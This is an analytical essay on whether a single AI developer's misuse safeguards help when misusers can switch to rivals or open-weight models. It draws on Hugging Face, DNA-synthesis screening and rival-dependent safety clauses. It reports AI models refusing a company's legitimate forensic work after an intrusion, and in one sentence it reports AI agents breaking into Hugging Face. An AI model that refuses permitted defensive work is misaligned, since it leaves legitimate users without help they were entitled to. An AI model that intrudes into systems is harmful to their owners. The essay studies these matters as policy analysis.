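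### When defenders leave

The clearest case of a user switching models because of a refusal is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. CNA reports that leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse data from the intrusion because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models whose safeguards hindered the work.

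This is better evidence of switching than the forum posts, because the user gave the refusals as the reason for switching. It also shows that an open-weight model was good enough for at least this forensic work, but not that GLM-5.2 could have carried out the attack, or that misusers switch as readily as a company with many AI engineers.

Some people concluded that developers should loosen their safeguards. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards restrict them while attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

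In Commey's formal version of this argument, releasing a model helps only those who still lack an adequate substitute. Under the illustrative rates, that is about 39 percent of sophisticated adversaries (e^(−0.95)) and 50 percent of defenders (e^(−0.70)) after a year of restricted access. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then adds more capability for defenders than for these adversaries. However, opportunistic misusers would gain even more, because almost none of them would have a substitute. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

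The other reading is that developers should keep the safeguards and give more defenders vetted access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but only after the intrusion. A company under attack can't wait long for approval, so developers would have to vet likely victims in advance or admit them within hours. A victim less well known than Hugging Face might not get such a quick response.

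The second reading fits the facts better. The models refused because they lacked information about the user, which vetting can supply. Looser safeguards would also let through attackers who make similar requests, and the hacker in Uren's account shows how much help such an attacker can get. But wider vetting doesn't remove the need for a fallback outside the company, because a developer can reject or overlook an honest applicant.

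Most participants in this debate have products at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'. Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

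### Screening by DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for much longer: safeguards are voluntary, and only some suppliers adopt them. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule, which could be part of a dangerous virus. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have promised to check customers' orders and identities. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

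Orders for dangerous sequences are a tiny part of the market, so the remaining 20 percent could probably fill all of them. A developer's one unprotected product could create the same problem.

Suppliers that screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers included members of the consortium, so a misuser who could disguise an order would have had little need to go outside it. The fragments were harmless on their own and legal to sell, and turning them into a virus takes considerable skill. The test involved no real misusers, so it doesn't measure displacement, but it suggests that extending weak screening to the last 20 percent would have achieved little.

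Governments have moved slowly towards binding rules. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. This put pressure on suppliers through their customers, but did not require them to screen orders from anyone else. In May 2025, an executive order called for officials to revise or replace the framework. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would require suppliers to screen orders.

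A binding rule would also help suppliers that already screen, because they pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to those that don't. The same is true of AI developers, but a late rule would achieve less for AI. A DNA supplier that starts screening can still block the next dangerous order, but when a company stops publishing open-weight models, people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

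### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several AI developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if rivals' safeguards are weaker. The AI Lab Watch post quotes three of these clauses as they stood in 2025 and notes that xAI had no such clause. The table summarises them.

| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer |
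| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt the protocols in its own framework | Nothing stated in the clause |
| Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |

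OpenAI's clause comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version, which describes the clause. The rewrite may change the clause.

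Anthropic's clause is out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, the safeguards against novel weapons are a recommendation. A company can depart from a recommendation without an exception, so softer wording can have much the same effect as the old clause. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording was the loosest of the three because adoption of the whole framework could depend on what other companies did.

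These clauses apply the argument about outside options to a company's own promises. If misusers can get equal help elsewhere, strict safeguards inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. In its old clause, Anthropic argued explicitly that the added risk from its own models would then be small. But each company that relaxes its safeguards also becomes an outside option for misusers blocked by the others. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it.

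OpenAI tried to prevent a race to the bottom by promising to stay more protective than the developer that prompted the change. This limit may be weak when safeguards differ as much as FAR.AI found. If defeating OpenAI's safeguards took 100 times as much effort as defeating a rival's, OpenAI could cut that effort by 98 percent and its safeguards would still be twice as hard to defeat. Its promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully matters more, but to judge that risk OpenAI would need to know how many misusers already use the rival's model and how many more would come to OpenAI. No developer has published such figures.

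The clause also requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. This may be fairly easy for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards, but it is harder for a closed model. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If it doesn't know whether a laboratory does, it can't honestly invoke the clause against that laboratory.

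A rival's conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers are to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. As more dangerous models become available elsewhere, the same OpenAI model will seem to add less risk. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a change under the clause, but the framework does not require it to do so when baseline risk affects the advisers' judgement.

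### Is a lone commitment futile?

Uren argues that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks the hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer, and that governments should focus on making systems harder to attack. Such substitution is plausible for routine hacking, though the hacker's choice of two closed models is not evidence for it. The argument is weaker for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

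For those abilities, a safeguard can at least delay misuse. If a new closed model makes some kind of attack possible and an open-weight model matches it four to seven months later, misusers lose 17 to 29 percent of the first two years in which they could have used it. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders get that time only if other equally capable closed models also have good safeguards, because otherwise misusers can switch to a poorly protected one instead of waiting for an open-weight model.

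Switching can also take misusers time and effort. The closest comparison in Uren's article is Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that spread malware. Bumblebee, which the police disrupted in May 2024, was back by October, and another service, SystemBC, returned within three months. Some criminals moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys, until the police took that down too in November 2025. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their operations around newer alternatives. So the takedowns displaced crime but also made it harder. Changing AI models is probably easier than changing malware suppliers, particularly for groups with several accounts, and the open-weight models that AISI tested were cheaper to run.

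The third possible benefit is that the misuser ends up with a worse tool. BI.ZONE tested the uncensored models most popular on criminal forums and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. Their best scripts had broken or incomplete parts, which an experienced attacker could repair but a beginner could not. This suggests a lone commitment does more against beginners, who may be unable to use what they find elsewhere. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a reason for caution, because the best open-weight models may be considerably better than the products criminals sell one another.

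Despite these benefits, a developer can no longer monitor users who leave. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. If the same people had switched to an open-weight model on a private computer after a refusal, probably nobody would have noticed them. Developers therefore have a reason to investigate suspicious accounts as well as refuse their requests, since a refusal alone may prompt a dangerous person to go elsewhere.

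Acting alone can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost", and used this to argue for shared standards. OpenAI paused for safety and security work, not to prevent misuse by customers, but a company that refuses requests its rivals accept can similarly lose business.

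The value of one commitment therefore depends on how many others there are. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, no adequate open-weight model exists, and finding a way to misuse each model takes 30 days on average. Under Commey's rule that the rates add up, a misuser waits an average of 10 days when all three models are open to misuse. If one developer closes its gaps completely, the average wait rises to 15 days. If a second does so, it rises to 30, and if the third does too, no route is left. The first commitment adds the least delay, but it makes the next one more valuable.
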